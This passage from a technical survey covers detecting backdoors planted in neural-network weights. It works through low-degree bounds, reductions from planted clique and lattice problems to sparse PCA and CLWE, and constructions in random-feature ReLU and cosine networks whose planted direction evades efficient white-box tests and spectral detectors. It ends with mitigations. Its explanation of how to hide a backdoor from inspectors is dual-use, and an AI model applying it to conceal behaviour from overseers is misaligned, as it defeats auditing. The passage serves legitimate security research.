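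A low-degree bound seems to be reasonable evidence of hardness for planted clique, where it agrees with decades of failed attempts to find a better algorithm. For a distribution that nobody has attacked before, the bound is good evidence against pattern counting and against eigenvalue methods that rely on a clear gap, but only weak evidence against other methods. The bound is harder to interpret for hidden behaviors in networks, because a tamperer chooses the planted distribution and has no reason to choose a natural one. All the refutations of low-degree predictions so far involve deliberately designed structure. A tamperer who relied on a low-degree bound alone could therefore leave behind algebraic regularity that a clever test would detect.

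Weight matrices only partly meet Hopkins's conditions. Independent null entries are realistic for a layer that keeps its random starting values, but training adjusts all the weights to the same data, which makes them dependent. Buhai and colleagues give an example with dependent entries in which an eigenvalue computation beats low-degree polynomials. Their null matrices have no positive eigenvalue, and their planted matrices have a single, very small one. The advantage vanishes up to a degree of roughly $n^{1/3}$, because the gap between the null and planted matrices' largest eigenvalues shrinks as $n$ grows, and the trace method described above would need an enormous power to detect it. Computing the largest eigenvalue directly reveals the gap, even after noise is added. The correlation between any two null entries tends to zero in this example, so the same failure is possible even when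 weights look nearly independent. Mao mentions robust subspace recovery as another case in which a fast, noise-tolerant test beats low-degree polynomials.

Symmetry holds for some parts of a network. The units inside a hidden layer have no natural order, and if the starting weights are independent and identically distributed, ordinary training treats all the units alike. Reordering them permutes the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next. The inputs lack this symmetry because each has a fixed place, as with the first pixel of an image or an applicant's age. A weight matrix is also usually rectangular, with separate orderings for rows and columns, while Hopkins's conjecture concerns a single relabeling that acts on both. Buhai and colleagues allowed separate orderings for a three-way array with two short sides and one long one, and their test ran in polynomial time.

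The noise condition depends most on the tamperer. A backdoor tolerates some noise if it still works after someone rounds the weights or trains the network a little further. But the inspector receives the exact weights, and nobody has to add noise to them first. If the planted behavior creates exact relations among the weights, the inspector can still try elimination and lattice reduction, and a low-degree bound is not evidence that these methods fail.

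Wein's list of successes contains no distribution of trained weights, and none of the other works discussed in this section analyzes one. Such an analysis would be difficult because the formula for the advantage requires polynomials that are orthonormal under the null distribution, and nobody can write those down for networks produced by a long training run. Estimating them from examples would work only for the lowest degrees. A matrix with a million weights already has about $5\times10^{11}$ products of two different weights, and each honest network trained for comparison provides only one sample of each product.

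## Reductions from clique and lattice problems to hidden directions in Gaussian data

A reduction rules out every polynomial-time test if some other problem is hard, whereas a low-degree bound rules out one family of tests. The reduction is a fast algorithm that turns random inputs of the problem assumed to be hard into random inputs of a new problem, so any fast test for the new problem would also solve the original one. For hidden directions in Gaussian data, one chain of reductions leads from planted clique to sparse PCA detection, and another leads from lattice problems to CLWE. Goldwasser and colleagues use both for their results on white-box detection.

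### Null to null and planted to planted

In the theory of NP-hardness, a reduction only has to preserve the yes-or-no answer, and the inputs it produces may look very peculiar. That isn't enough for problems about random data, because a test that works on typical data may fail on peculiar data. An average-case reduction must therefore reproduce whole distributions. Let $R$ be the reduction, let $Q$ and $P$ be the null and planted distributions of the old problem, and let $Q'$ and $P'$ be those of the new one. The requirement is

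$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(R(Q),Q')\le\varepsilon_0,\qquad d_{\mathrm{TV}}(R(P),P')\le\varepsilon_1 .$$

A single algorithm has to meet both conditions without knowing whether its input is planted, let alone where the signal lies.

Total variation distance limits the advantage of every possible test, so if a test has advantage $a$ on the new problem, running $R$ and then the test gives an advantage of at least $a-\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_1$ on the old one. For example, if $a=0.9$ and both errors are 0.05, the advantage on the old problem is at least 0.8. Matching only a few averages would not give this guarantee, because a test might use other features of the data.

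The clique reduction needs to convert coin tosses into Gaussian numbers. For each pair of vertices in a graph, the number should have the $N(0,1)$ density $\varphi$ if a fair coin decided the edge, and the $N(\mu,1)$ density $\varphi_\mu$, for some small $\mu$, if the pair lies in the clique. The reduction draws from $\varphi_\mu$ if the pair has an edge and from $2\varphi-\varphi_\mu$ if it doesn't. A fair coin mixes these equally, so the number's density is their average, which is exactly $\varphi$. A pair inside the clique always has an edge, so its number comes from $\varphi_\mu$.

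The only flaw is that $2\varphi-\varphi_\mu$ becomes negative far out in the tail, where both densities need a small correction. For $\mu=0.1$ this happens about 7 standard deviations from zero, and the correction adds a total variation error of less than $10^{-11}$ per pair. Over the 50 million pairs of a graph with 10,000 vertices, the total error stays below 0.001.

### A sparse direction with extra variance

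In sparse PCA detection the data are $m$ samples, each a vector of $d$ numbers. Under the null distribution every sample comes from $N(0,I)$, so the coordinates are independent and have variance 1. Under the planted distribution the samples come from

$$N(0,\;I+\theta vv^{\top}),$$

where $v$ is a random unit vector with $k$ nonzero entries, each equal to $\pm1/\sqrt k$. The variance along $v$ is $1+\theta$, and in every perpendicular direction it is 1.

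The simplest test checks the variance of each coordinate separately. A coordinate in the support of $v$ has variance $1+\theta/k$, while the sample variance of a coordinate over $m$ null samples fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2/m}$. The largest of $d$ such fluctuations is of order $\sqrt{\log d/m}$, so the test works once $\theta$ exceeds about $k\sqrt{\log d/m}$.

One test uses the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, which is the largest variance in any direction, sparse or not. For pure noise, this eigenvalue is about $(1+\sqrt{d/m})^2$, and the test detects the planted direction only if $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/m}$. Exhaustive search instead tries every set of $k$ coordinates with every choice of signs. The logarithm of the number of candidates is about $k\log d$, so the largest chance fluctuation among them is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/m}$.

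The table gives these thresholds for $d=10{,}000$ and $m=100{,}000$, without their constant factors.

| Nonzero entries $k$ | Exhaustive search | Coordinate-wise test | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 9.6 | 0.32 |

When $k=10$ and $\theta=0.08$, each of the ten special coordinates has variance 1.008, which is 1.8 standard deviations above 1. That is too small to pick them out individually, because chance alone puts some of the 10,000 coordinates nearly 4 standard deviations above 1. The variance along $v$ is 18 standard deviations above 1, compared with about 13 for the best wrong candidate. Exhaustive search would therefore find $v$, but it would have to try about $10^{36}$ directions.

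The gap also grows with the dimension. Wein describes this gap for the related task of recovering $v$ when $m$ is proportional to $d$. If $k=d^{0.3}$, recovery is possible in principle once $\theta$ reaches $d^{-0.35}$, but known fast algorithms need $\theta$ to reach $d^{-0.2}$.

### From a clique to a sparse direction

Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet published the first reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA in 2013. They wrote the edges between two groups of vertices as a table of $+1$s and $-1$s, flipped the sign of each row at random and treated the rows as samples. In the planted case, the rows of clique vertices have equal entries in all the clique's columns, which adds variance along a sparse direction. The samples are strings of signs rather than Gaussian vectors, so the theorem covers only tests that work for a broad class of distributions. It does not rule out a test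 designed for exactly Gaussian data.

Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler closed this loophole in 2019 with a reduction to Gaussian samples that reaches the limit of known algorithms at every sparsity. The following steps sketch the reduction for $k$ up to about $\sqrt d$, starting from a graph with $2n$ vertices that may contain a hidden clique of $2K$ vertices.

1. Split the vertices at random into two halves, and keep only the pairs with one vertex in each. This leaves a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, in which the clique fills a block of about $K$ rows and $K$ columns.
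2. Convert the entries into Gaussian numbers as above, so that the block has mean $\mu$ and everything else has mean 0.
3. Discard columns at random until about $k$ of the clique's columns remain. Then add columns of pure noise until there are $d$, and shuffle them.
4. Multiply the table by a random rotation, which replaces its rows with random mixtures of them, and keep $m$ of the new rows as samples.

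Rotating independent Gaussian noise gives independent Gaussian noise again, so null goes to null. In the planted case, the rotation spreads the $K$ clique rows evenly over all the rows. Each new row then contains the sparse direction $v$ with a random, nearly Gaussian coefficient, and the extra variance along $v$ is

$$\theta=\mu^2\,\frac{kK}{n}.$$

With $K$ just below $\sqrt n$ and $m$ just below $n$, this comes to $k/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors and small powers of $n$. Coordinate-wise tests begin to work at the same point, so no fast test can do much better than looking at one coordinate at a time if the planted clique conjecture holds.

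Unlike this sketch, a full proof has to correct for small fluctuations in $K$ and $k$. The coefficients of $v$ are also not quite independent, because they are coordinates of a single vector of fixed length. This dependence adds an error of order $m/n$ in total variation, which tends to zero if $m$ grows more slowly than $n$.

Brennan and Bresler also showed that a weaker planted clique conjecture is enough to prove hardness for very sparse directions. If a fast algorithm existed for all cliques larger than $n^{0.3}$ but smaller ones remained hard, the known sparse PCA tests would still be essentially optimal for $k$ below about $d^{0.1}$.

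### A nearly periodic direction

Extra variance is a fairly conspicuous signal. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced a much fainter one in 2021 with CLWE. The null distribution is again $N(0,I)$ in $d$ dimensions. The planted distribution has a secret unit vector $w$, uniformly random, and the density

$$p_w(y)\;\propto\;e^{-\|y\|^2/2}\sum_{j\in\mathbb Z}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\gamma\langle w,y\rangle-j)^2}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

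The data are Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to $w$. Along $w$, they gather in thin layers about $1/\gamma$ apart and $\beta/\gamma$ thick, so $\gamma$ is a frequency and $\beta$ is a noise level. In another version of the problem, each sample is a Gaussian vector $y$ paired with the value of $\gamma\langle w,y\rangle$ plus noise, modulo 1. The reduction from this version to the layered one keeps only the vectors $y$ whose paired value is close to 0. In the null case, that value is independent of $y$, so the remaining vectors are still Gaussian.

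Let $d=100$, $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=0.01$, so the layers are 0.1 apart and 0.001 thick. Anyone who knows $w$ can average $\cos(2\pi\gamma\langle w,y\rangle)$ over ten samples and get nearly 1 for planted data and around 0 for null data. Without $w$, low-degree polynomials have practically no advantage, because the variance along $w$ differs from 1 by about $10^{-853}$ and the other low moments are similarly close to their Gaussian values. Exhaustive search over a fine grid of directions would still succeed with on the order of $d\log d$ samples.

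The signal is this faint only because the frequency $\gamma$ is high. The difference in variance shrinks roughly like $e^{-20\gamma^2}$, and at $\gamma=0.5$ it is 14%, which is easy to see. Bruna and colleagues used this difference in an algorithm that takes about $e^{O(\gamma^2)}$ steps, which is less than exponential in $d$ whenever $\gamma$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$. Their hardness theorem applies once $\gamma$ reaches a constant times $\sqrt d$.

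### From lattices to CLWE

The two standard lattice problems in that theorem are to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector and to find $d$ linearly independent short vectors. A fast test for CLWE, with noise $\beta$ no smaller than some inverse power of $d$, would give a fast quantum algorithm that solves both problems up to a polynomial factor in *every* lattice of dimension $d$. CLWE is therefore hard if these approximation problems are hard for quantum computers on some lattices. Planted clique has no comparable guarantee, because its hardness conjecture is directly about random graphs.

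The proof makes CLWE samples from an arbitrary lattice. The *dual lattice* consists of the vectors that have a whole-number inner product with every lattice vector. Suppose we want to find a dual vector $u$ given a nearby point $x=u+h$, where $h$ is small. We draw a random lattice vector $y$ and compute $\langle y,x\rangle$ modulo 1. Since $\langle y,u\rangle$ is a whole number, the result equals $\langle y,h\rangle$ modulo 1. With a little noise to blur the lattice, $y$ looks like a plain Gaussian vector, and $y$ and the computed value together form a CLWE sample whose secret direction is that of $h$. A fast test for CLWE can then guide a search for $h$. A quantum procedure uses the ability to find nearby dual vectors to produce shorter lattice vectors, and repeating the whole cycle makes them very short.

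The method goes back to *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024; first published in 2005), which reduces the same lattice problems to ordinary *learning with errors* (LWE). LWE now underlies much of cryptography. Its secret is a list $s$ of $n$ whole numbers modulo $q$. Each sample consists of a list $a$ of random coefficients and the value $\langle a,s\rangle+e$ modulo $q$, where $e$ is a small random error. The task is to tell these values from uniformly random ones.

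Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan connected the two problems directly in 2022. Their reduction divides the coefficients by $q$, which gives numbers between 0 and 1, and adds a little noise to fill the gaps between multiples of $1/q$. It then replaces each number with a Gaussian one that has the same fractional part. This doesn't change the inner product with $s$ modulo 1, because the entries of $s$ are integers. Finally, a random rotation makes the direction of $s$ uniformly random.

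The conversion introduces very little error, because the fractional part of a Gaussian number with standard deviation 2 has a density that is uniform to within about $10^{-34}$. A slightly larger standard deviation makes the error negligible as $n$ grows. The frequency $\gamma$ is proportional to the length of $s$, so the reduction must first replace $s$ with a secret that has few nonzero entries.

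With this link, the case for CLWE's hardness no longer depends on a quantum reduction, because earlier work had already reduced a lattice problem to LWE classically. Gupte and colleagues also found a reduction from CLWE to LWE, so any attack on LWE would carry over to CLWE for corresponding parameters.

### Why the noise is essential

CLWE is easy without noise ($\beta=0$), because every sample then satisfies $\gamma\langle w,y_i\rangle=z_i$ for some unknown integer $z_i$. Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions satisfy a linear relation $\sum c_iy_i=0$, which the inspector can calculate, and so $\sum c_iz_i=0$ as well. In the example above, nearly all the $z_i$ lie between $-30$ and $30$, which leaves about $10^{180}$ combinations. If the samples are known to enough correct digits, only the right combination satisfies $\sum c_iz_i=0$, and the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm finds it in polynomial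 time. The inspector can then solve for $w$.

When $\beta=0.01$, the sum is only roughly zero, and more than $10^{175}$ combinations fit about equally well. Together, a few hundred samples give enough rough equations to determine the answer, but no known fast algorithm can solve them.

Low-degree polynomials fail with or without the noise, so a low-degree bound would wrongly suggest that the noiseless problem is hard. The lattice reductions apply only when there is enough noise. This noise is part of the planted distribution, so even an inspector who has every weight to full precision can't remove it.

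LWE has a similar limit. Regev's theorem requires errors of size about $\sqrt n$ or more. In 2011, Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge found an algebraic attack that runs in subexponential time when the errors are smaller than that.

### How much advantage a fast test keeps

A reduction from planted clique cannot prove that fast tests have negligible advantage, because they already have a non-negligible advantage on planted clique. Counting edges has an advantage of about $0.28\,k^2/n$ when the clique is small. For a clique of $n^{0.4}$ vertices, this shrinks only as $n^{-0.2}$, and it is still 0.3% at $n=10^{10}$. In sparse PCA, an inspector can add up the squares of all the numbers in the data. In the example with $k=10$ and $\theta=0.08$, the planted direction raises this total by 0.18 standard deviations, which gives an advantage of about 0.07. If the inspector had 500 independent data sets, either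 all null or all planted, the combined shift would be 4 standard deviations and the advantage would be about 0.95.

For CLWE, even a small advantage would contradict the lattice assumption, because CLWE is supposed to stay hard with any polynomial number of samples. Suppose a fast test had an advantage of $1/d^2$. We could run it on $d^5$ fresh batches of samples, rotating each batch at random so that its secret direction is independent of the others, and average the answers to get a nearly perfect test that still runs in polynomial time. If no such test exists, every fast test must have negligible advantage.

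The same argument doesn't work for sparse PCA, because its difficulty depends on the number of samples. Splitting a fixed number of samples into batches weakens the signal in each batch, and adding enough samples makes the problem easy.

The two assumptions also differ in the lower bounds on running time they can support. Exhaustive search solves planted clique in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, so a reduction from planted clique can't prove that a problem takes longer than that. The best known attacks on ordinary LWE with suitable parameters take exponential time.

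Lattice assumptions can also explain gaps in problems without a planted signal. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning* (2025) considers how to choose $m$ signs so that $n$ random weighted sums of them all stay small. The best fast algorithms reach a bound of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, although much smaller values are possible. If approximating the shortest vector is hard for some lattices, no fast algorithm can do substantially better.

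The table sets both kinds of reduction beside low-degree bounds.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it takes on trust | Advantage left to fast tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-degree bound | A large separation by any polynomial up to some degree | Other fast algorithms do no better | No guarantee |
| Reduction from planted clique | Every polynomial-time test that keeps a fixed advantage | Random graphs hide cliques well below $\sqrt n$ from all fast tests | Tends to zero |
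| Reduction from lattice problems | Every polynomial-time test with more than a negligible advantage | Some lattices are hard | Negligible |

The counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture don't weaken either kind of reduction, because a reduction also covers algebraic tests. But a reduction applies only to one exact pair of distributions, so even a small change to the planted distribution requires a new proof, whereas a low-degree calculation is usually easy to repeat. For a deliberately designed signal, a reduction is much stronger evidence of hardness than a low-degree calculation.

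### The assumptions in December 2026

The planted clique conjecture has not been refuted. The algorithms that Kunisky and Mao published in September 2026 lower the constant in front of $\sqrt n$ but leave cliques of smaller order as hard as before. Theorists have also connected the conjecture to other problems, and Kunisky and Mao list sparse PCA, hidden submatrices, dense subgraphs and several kinds of clustering. A sufficiently good algorithm for any of these would refute the conjecture, so every failed attempt to find one is some evidence for it.

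Lattice problems have had a more eventful year. On November 30, 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain *module lattices*, which have an algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. An unreleased Claude model found it, as Cornelißen (2026), in *KI und Kryptografie*, reports. The running time appears in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review such findings. For a lattice with $r$ components, each of degree $n$, the algorithm takes about

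$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(r)\,\log n}$$

steps. For a fixed number of components this is quasi-polynomial, far less than anyone had expected. It applies to structured versions of LWE, on which two US encryption standards rest.

CLWE doesn't depend on these lattices. Bruna and colleagues start from arbitrary lattices, and Gupte and colleagues start from ordinary LWE, whose coefficients are all independent and random. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either kind. Other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, likewise describes the generic problems as apparently unbroken. An algorithm for one special family of lattices also wouldn't refute a worst-case assumption, because other lattices could still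 be hard.

The attack is also far from practical. The standardized schemes use degrees of only 256, 512 or 1024 (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), while the attack needs extremely large ones. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards with it would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, many more than older attacks need.

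Attacks on LWE using ordinary computers have also improved in theory. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, that solving certain logic puzzles takes fully exponential time. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a text written by ChatGPT, used this result to derive a slightly faster attack on structured LWE and extended the method to ordinary LWE. The main bound beats exponential time only for errors much smaller than the $\sqrt n$ that Regev's theorem requires. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables. None of these results undermines the claim that solving LWE takes more than polynomial time.

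*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, August 2026) presented a method that would have solved general lattice problems and ordinary LWE on a quantum computer. The argument turned out to be wrong, and *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox) links to a refutation. If the argument had been right, an inspector with a large quantum computer would have had a polynomial-time test for CLWE.

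## Random-feature networks with a direction no known efficient test can find

The hidden directions of sparse PCA and CLWE can occur in a neural network whose first layer consists of Gaussian random numbers that training never changes. In such a *random-feature network*, the first layer turns each input into many random features, and training only decides how to combine them. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed in 2007 that these networks can approximate some learning methods that need much more computation. Goldwasser and colleagues proved for two networks of this kind that no efficient test can reliably find a planted direction, even given all the weights, unless planted clique or lattice problems are easier than theorists believe.

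### Honest training as the standard of comparison

Their definition compares the network $h_n$ that a fixed honest training algorithm produces with the network $\tilde h_n$ that the tampering trainer produces together with a secret key. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to the honest algorithm if every polynomial-time test $A$ satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h_n)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h_n)=1]\bigr|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

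for every distribution of training examples, where $n^{-\omega(1)}$ stands for a negligible quantity.

This definition depends on the honest training algorithm, so the same tampered network could be undetectable relative to one algorithm and easy to detect relative to another. An inspector who doesn't know which algorithm the trainer was supposed to use has no null distribution to test against.

The definition also requires tampered networks to be about as accurate as honestly trained ones, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. Inputs that activate the backdoor must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

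Undetectable backdoors can make it impossible to certify robustness efficiently. An *adversarial example* is an input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount to make the network give a different output. Suppose a training algorithm always produced networks without adversarial examples, and someone planted a backdoor that was undetectable with respect to that algorithm. Every input to the tampered network would then have an adversarial example. No efficient procedure could certify the honest networks and reject the tampered ones, because it would detect the backdoor. This is the earlier result that refutation is at least as hard as detection, applied to neural networks.

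### From networks to rows of numbers

Let the network have $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units. Hidden unit $i$ has a row of $d$ weights, $g_i$, and takes its inner product with the input, $\langle g_i,x\rangle$. The rows are drawn independently from $N(0,I_d)$ under the null distribution, and from another distribution with a secret direction under the planted one. The tampering trainer computes the rest of the network from the rows and the training data with the honest algorithm, so the two cases differ only in how the rows are drawn.

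Detecting a tampered network is therefore exactly as hard as detecting the secret direction in the rows. Suppose we had a fast detector for networks and someone gave us $m$ rows of unknown origin. We could use them as a first layer, train the rest ourselves and run the detector. Null rows would give exactly the distribution of honest networks, and planted rows would give exactly the distribution of tampered ones, so the detector would distinguish the two kinds of rows with the same advantage. Conversely, anyone who has the network can read its first-layer rows and run a detector for the secret direction on them.

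For the same reason, the training data don't help the inspector. Given the rows, the data and the output layer have the same distribution in both cases. The argument holds for any efficient method of training the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues' result for cosine features even covers methods that guarantee robustness for linear classifiers.

### Extra variance in a ReLU network

In the simpler of the two networks, each hidden unit computes $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ and replaces negative values with zero (ReLU). The network averages these features and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The trainer uses the data only to choose $\tau$.

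The two hypotheses about the rows are

$$Q:\; g_i\sim N(0,I_d),\qquad P:\; g_i\sim N(0,\,I_d+\theta vv^{\top}),$$

where $v$ is a secret unit vector with $k$ nonzero entries. This is sparse PCA detection, with the hidden units as samples. The direction matters for the network's behavior because inputs shifted along $v$ produce larger features on average.

A fast and reliable detector for these networks would give a fast and reliable test for sparse PCA, and so, by Brennan and Bresler's reduction, for planted clique. This hardness claim holds only when $\theta$ is below the threshold for tests that check the coordinates one by one. Goldwasser and colleagues allow $\theta$ to be any constant when $m$ is proportional to $d$, but if $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, such tests detect a constant $\theta$ in a large enough network.

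Consider a network with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and a secret direction with 30 nonzero entries. Without constant factors, exhaustive search works above

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{30\times 9.2}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.17 .$$

The coordinate-wise test needs $\theta\approx 0.9$, and the top eigenvalue reveals the direction only above $\theta=1$. The search must cover about $10^{87}$ possible sets of 30 inputs.

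At $\theta=0.5$, which lies inside the gap, each of the 30 special columns of the weight matrix has variance 1.017. With 10,000 rows, this is 1.2 standard deviations above 1, while the highest variance among the other columns is nearly 4 standard deviations above 1 by chance alone. Along $v$, however, the variance is 1.5, which is 35 standard deviations above 1.

A search could try every set of 30 inputs with every choice of signs and output "planted" if the variance along any of these directions exceeds 1.4. There are about $10^{96}$ directions to check, yet the probability that an honest network has any with variance above 1.4 is less than $10^{-40}$. The search would also almost never miss a tampered network. Restoring the constants raises the threshold at which exhaustive search starts to work from 0.17 to about 0.33, so the gap is somewhat narrower than the formulas without constants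 suggest.

An intermediate approach is to search for part of $v$, such as a dozen of its coordinates. The variance along that part is about 1.2, roughly the largest value that chance produces among all directions with twelve nonzero entries of equal size. Searching for twelve coordinates cuts the number of candidates from $10^{96}$ to around $10^{43}$, which is still far too many to check. At $\theta=0.9$, groups of four or five coordinates would be enough, and there are only about $4\times10^{14}$ groups of four. As with planted clique, the required computation grows gradually as the signal weakens.

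The network's width matters a great deal because each hidden unit gives the inspector another sample. The table again uses $d=10{,}000$ and $k=30$ and omits constant factors.

| Hidden units | Exhaustive search | Coordinate-wise test | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

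The direction with $\theta=0.5$ is out of reach with 10,000 hidden units and easy to find with 100,000.

As in sparse PCA generally, summing the squares of all the weights does better than guessing even inside the gap, with a distinguishing advantage of 0.14 here. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that efficient tests' advantage tends to zero here but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The ReLU network therefore meets only a weaker version of the definition above, in which fast tests can't become reliable.

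### Half-integers in a cosine network

The other network uses the random Fourier features of Rahimi and Recht. Each hidden unit computes

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr),$$

where $b_i$ is a random phase between 0 and 1. Any efficient method for training linear classifiers can then set the output weights, as long as the network's total is never too close to zero on valid inputs.

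Under the null distribution, the rows again come from $N(0,I_d)$. Under the planted distribution, they lie in thin layers, as in CLWE, along a secret vector $\omega$ with $s$ nonzero entries and length $2\sqrt s$. The layers are placed so that $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ is always extremely close to a half-integer, such as $-0.5$ or $3.5$. Adding $\omega$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a period, plus or minus whole periods, so all the features change sign and the decision flips.

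A fast detector with more than a negligible advantage would give a fast test for CLWE, which the lattice assumption rules out. The test would take samples in $s$ dimensions that are either plain Gaussian or layered around half-integers, add $d-s$ coordinates of independent Gaussian noise, and put all $d$ coordinates in a random order. It would then choose the phases, train the output layer and run the detector on the resulting network, which is honest if the samples were plain and tampered if they were layered. Since CLWE stays hard with any polynomial number of samples, making the network wider doesn't help the inspector as it does for ReLU.

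An inspector with unlimited computing time could still detect the tampering by exhaustive search. Let $d=10{,}000$ and $s=100$, so that $\omega$ has length 20. For a wrong candidate, the inner product with an honest row is within 0.01 of a half-integer about 2% of the time, so the probability that 10,000 honest rows all fit the same candidate is about $10^{-16{,}990}$. Trying every set of 100 inputs and a fine grid of vectors on each set takes fewer than $10^{700}$ candidates, so a false match is practically impossible. A tampered network matches at the grid points nearest to $\omega$. The total variation distance between honest and tampered weights is therefore close to 1, and the tampering stays hidden only because the inspector's computing time is limited.

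Because $\omega$ is sparse, the reduction starts from CLWE in $s$ dimensions, so the proof for this example depends on lattice problems in 100 dimensions rather than 10,000. Encryption schemes use several hundred dimensions, which is far more than 100. An inspector who doesn't know which 100 inputs matter may face a harder problem, but the theorem doesn't establish this. If the direction were spread over all 10,000 inputs, the guarantee would rest on lattice problems in 10,000 dimensions, but the direction's length would be 200 instead of 20. The theorem requires only that $s$ grow as some fixed power of $d$, which is enough for a result about polynomial time but provides little information about a particular network.

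Earlier work on backdoor detection often computed eigenvalues to look for unusual directions in a network's internal activity. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these spectral methods must fail on the cosine network because they are efficient tests. On the ReLU network, they can be reliable only outside the gap.

### How far the theorems reach

Bogdanov and colleagues observe that both results apply only to networks with one hidden layer. The theorems also assume that the first layer keeps its random starting values. That assumption supplies the null distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, but it fails for pre-trained models. Later work has tried to extend the sparse PCA argument to pre-trained models, which requires a different null distribution.

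The ReLU network is also a very poor classifier. For an honest first layer, the average feature is close to $\|x\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so it depends almost entirely on the length of the input. Inputs of length 1 all give about 0.40, with random variation of about 0.006 when there are 10,000 hidden units. Eggen and colleagues likewise doubt that a network trained through a single threshold could generalize well. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction as a demonstration of the idea and say they did not try to optimize it.

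The tampering trainer must control the random draws but can otherwise run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. This makes the result stronger in one respect, because proof that the trainer used the right algorithm and data would not protect a client unless it also covered the random numbers.

It is unclear whether a planted direction would survive the training that usually follows the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues left this question open for both random-feature networks. But they proved that for every network there is another, of roughly proportional size, that computes the same function and that gradient descent (the standard training method) leaves unchanged, whatever the training goal.

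Using the backdoor can also reveal the planted direction. An observer who sees one input before and after activation can subtract one version from the other to recover the direction, up to its length. Checking the rows along that direction then takes a fraction of a second. The theorems concern an inspector who has the network and the training data but has never seen the backdoor in use.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyze whether people without the key could find adversarial examples that are just as good. Bogdanov and colleagues report that they can in the CLWE case, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder and an efficient outsider can do, and by that measure the key gives its holder no advantage in the cosine network.

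A short calculation makes this plausible. In an honest cosine network, the correlation between a feature's values at two inputs a distance $r$ apart is $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$, which is below 1% at $r=0.5$. The network's outputs at two inputs that far apart are therefore nearly unrelated unless the training data tie them together, so trying a few random shifts of length 0.5 would probably flip the decision. By comparison, the secret vector in the example has length 20.

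The ReLU network has a similar weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues' analysis requires a shift longer than $1/\theta$, which is 2 for $\theta=0.5$, on inputs of length 1. A shift of length 2 along $v$ raises the average feature from 0.40 to about 1.06. A shift of the same length in any other direction perpendicular to the input raises it to 0.89, because the input gets longer. Increasing the length of that shift to 2.45 raises the average to 1.06 without the key. A simple check on input length would stop all of these shifts.

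None of this makes the planted direction easier to find, but it does mean that a network can contain a direction that no efficient test finds and that is of very little use to its owner. A proof of undetectability does not by itself show how much harm the planted behavior can do.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, every classifier has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box test can distinguish from the original. Finding an input on which the two differ would require forging a signature. However, the part of the network that checks signatures is visible in the weights, and Eggen and colleagues say that white-box inspection easily finds it.

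### Protection without detection

The theorems rule out efficient detection, but clients may not need to detect a backdoor if they can make it impossible or useless.

The most direct remedy is to prevent the trainer from tampering with the random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this: the client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. For the networks above, the first option would take little computation. The client sends a seed for a random number generator, regenerates the 100 million first-layer weights and compares them with those delivered. If they match, the rows come from the null distribution and contain no planted direction.

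This check doesn't cover the output layer. To verify that layer too, the client needs a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, and producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit in that the method suits a client who knows exactly which algorithm to run and lacks only the computers to run it. Many clients hire a trainer for the trainer's expertise, so they have no agreed algorithm to verify.

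#### Smoothing the input

A client can also leave the network as it is and change how they use it. Instead of evaluating the network $h$ at $x$, they evaluate it at many noisy copies of $x$ and average the results. Let $\tilde h$ be this average for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. If the outputs of $h$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

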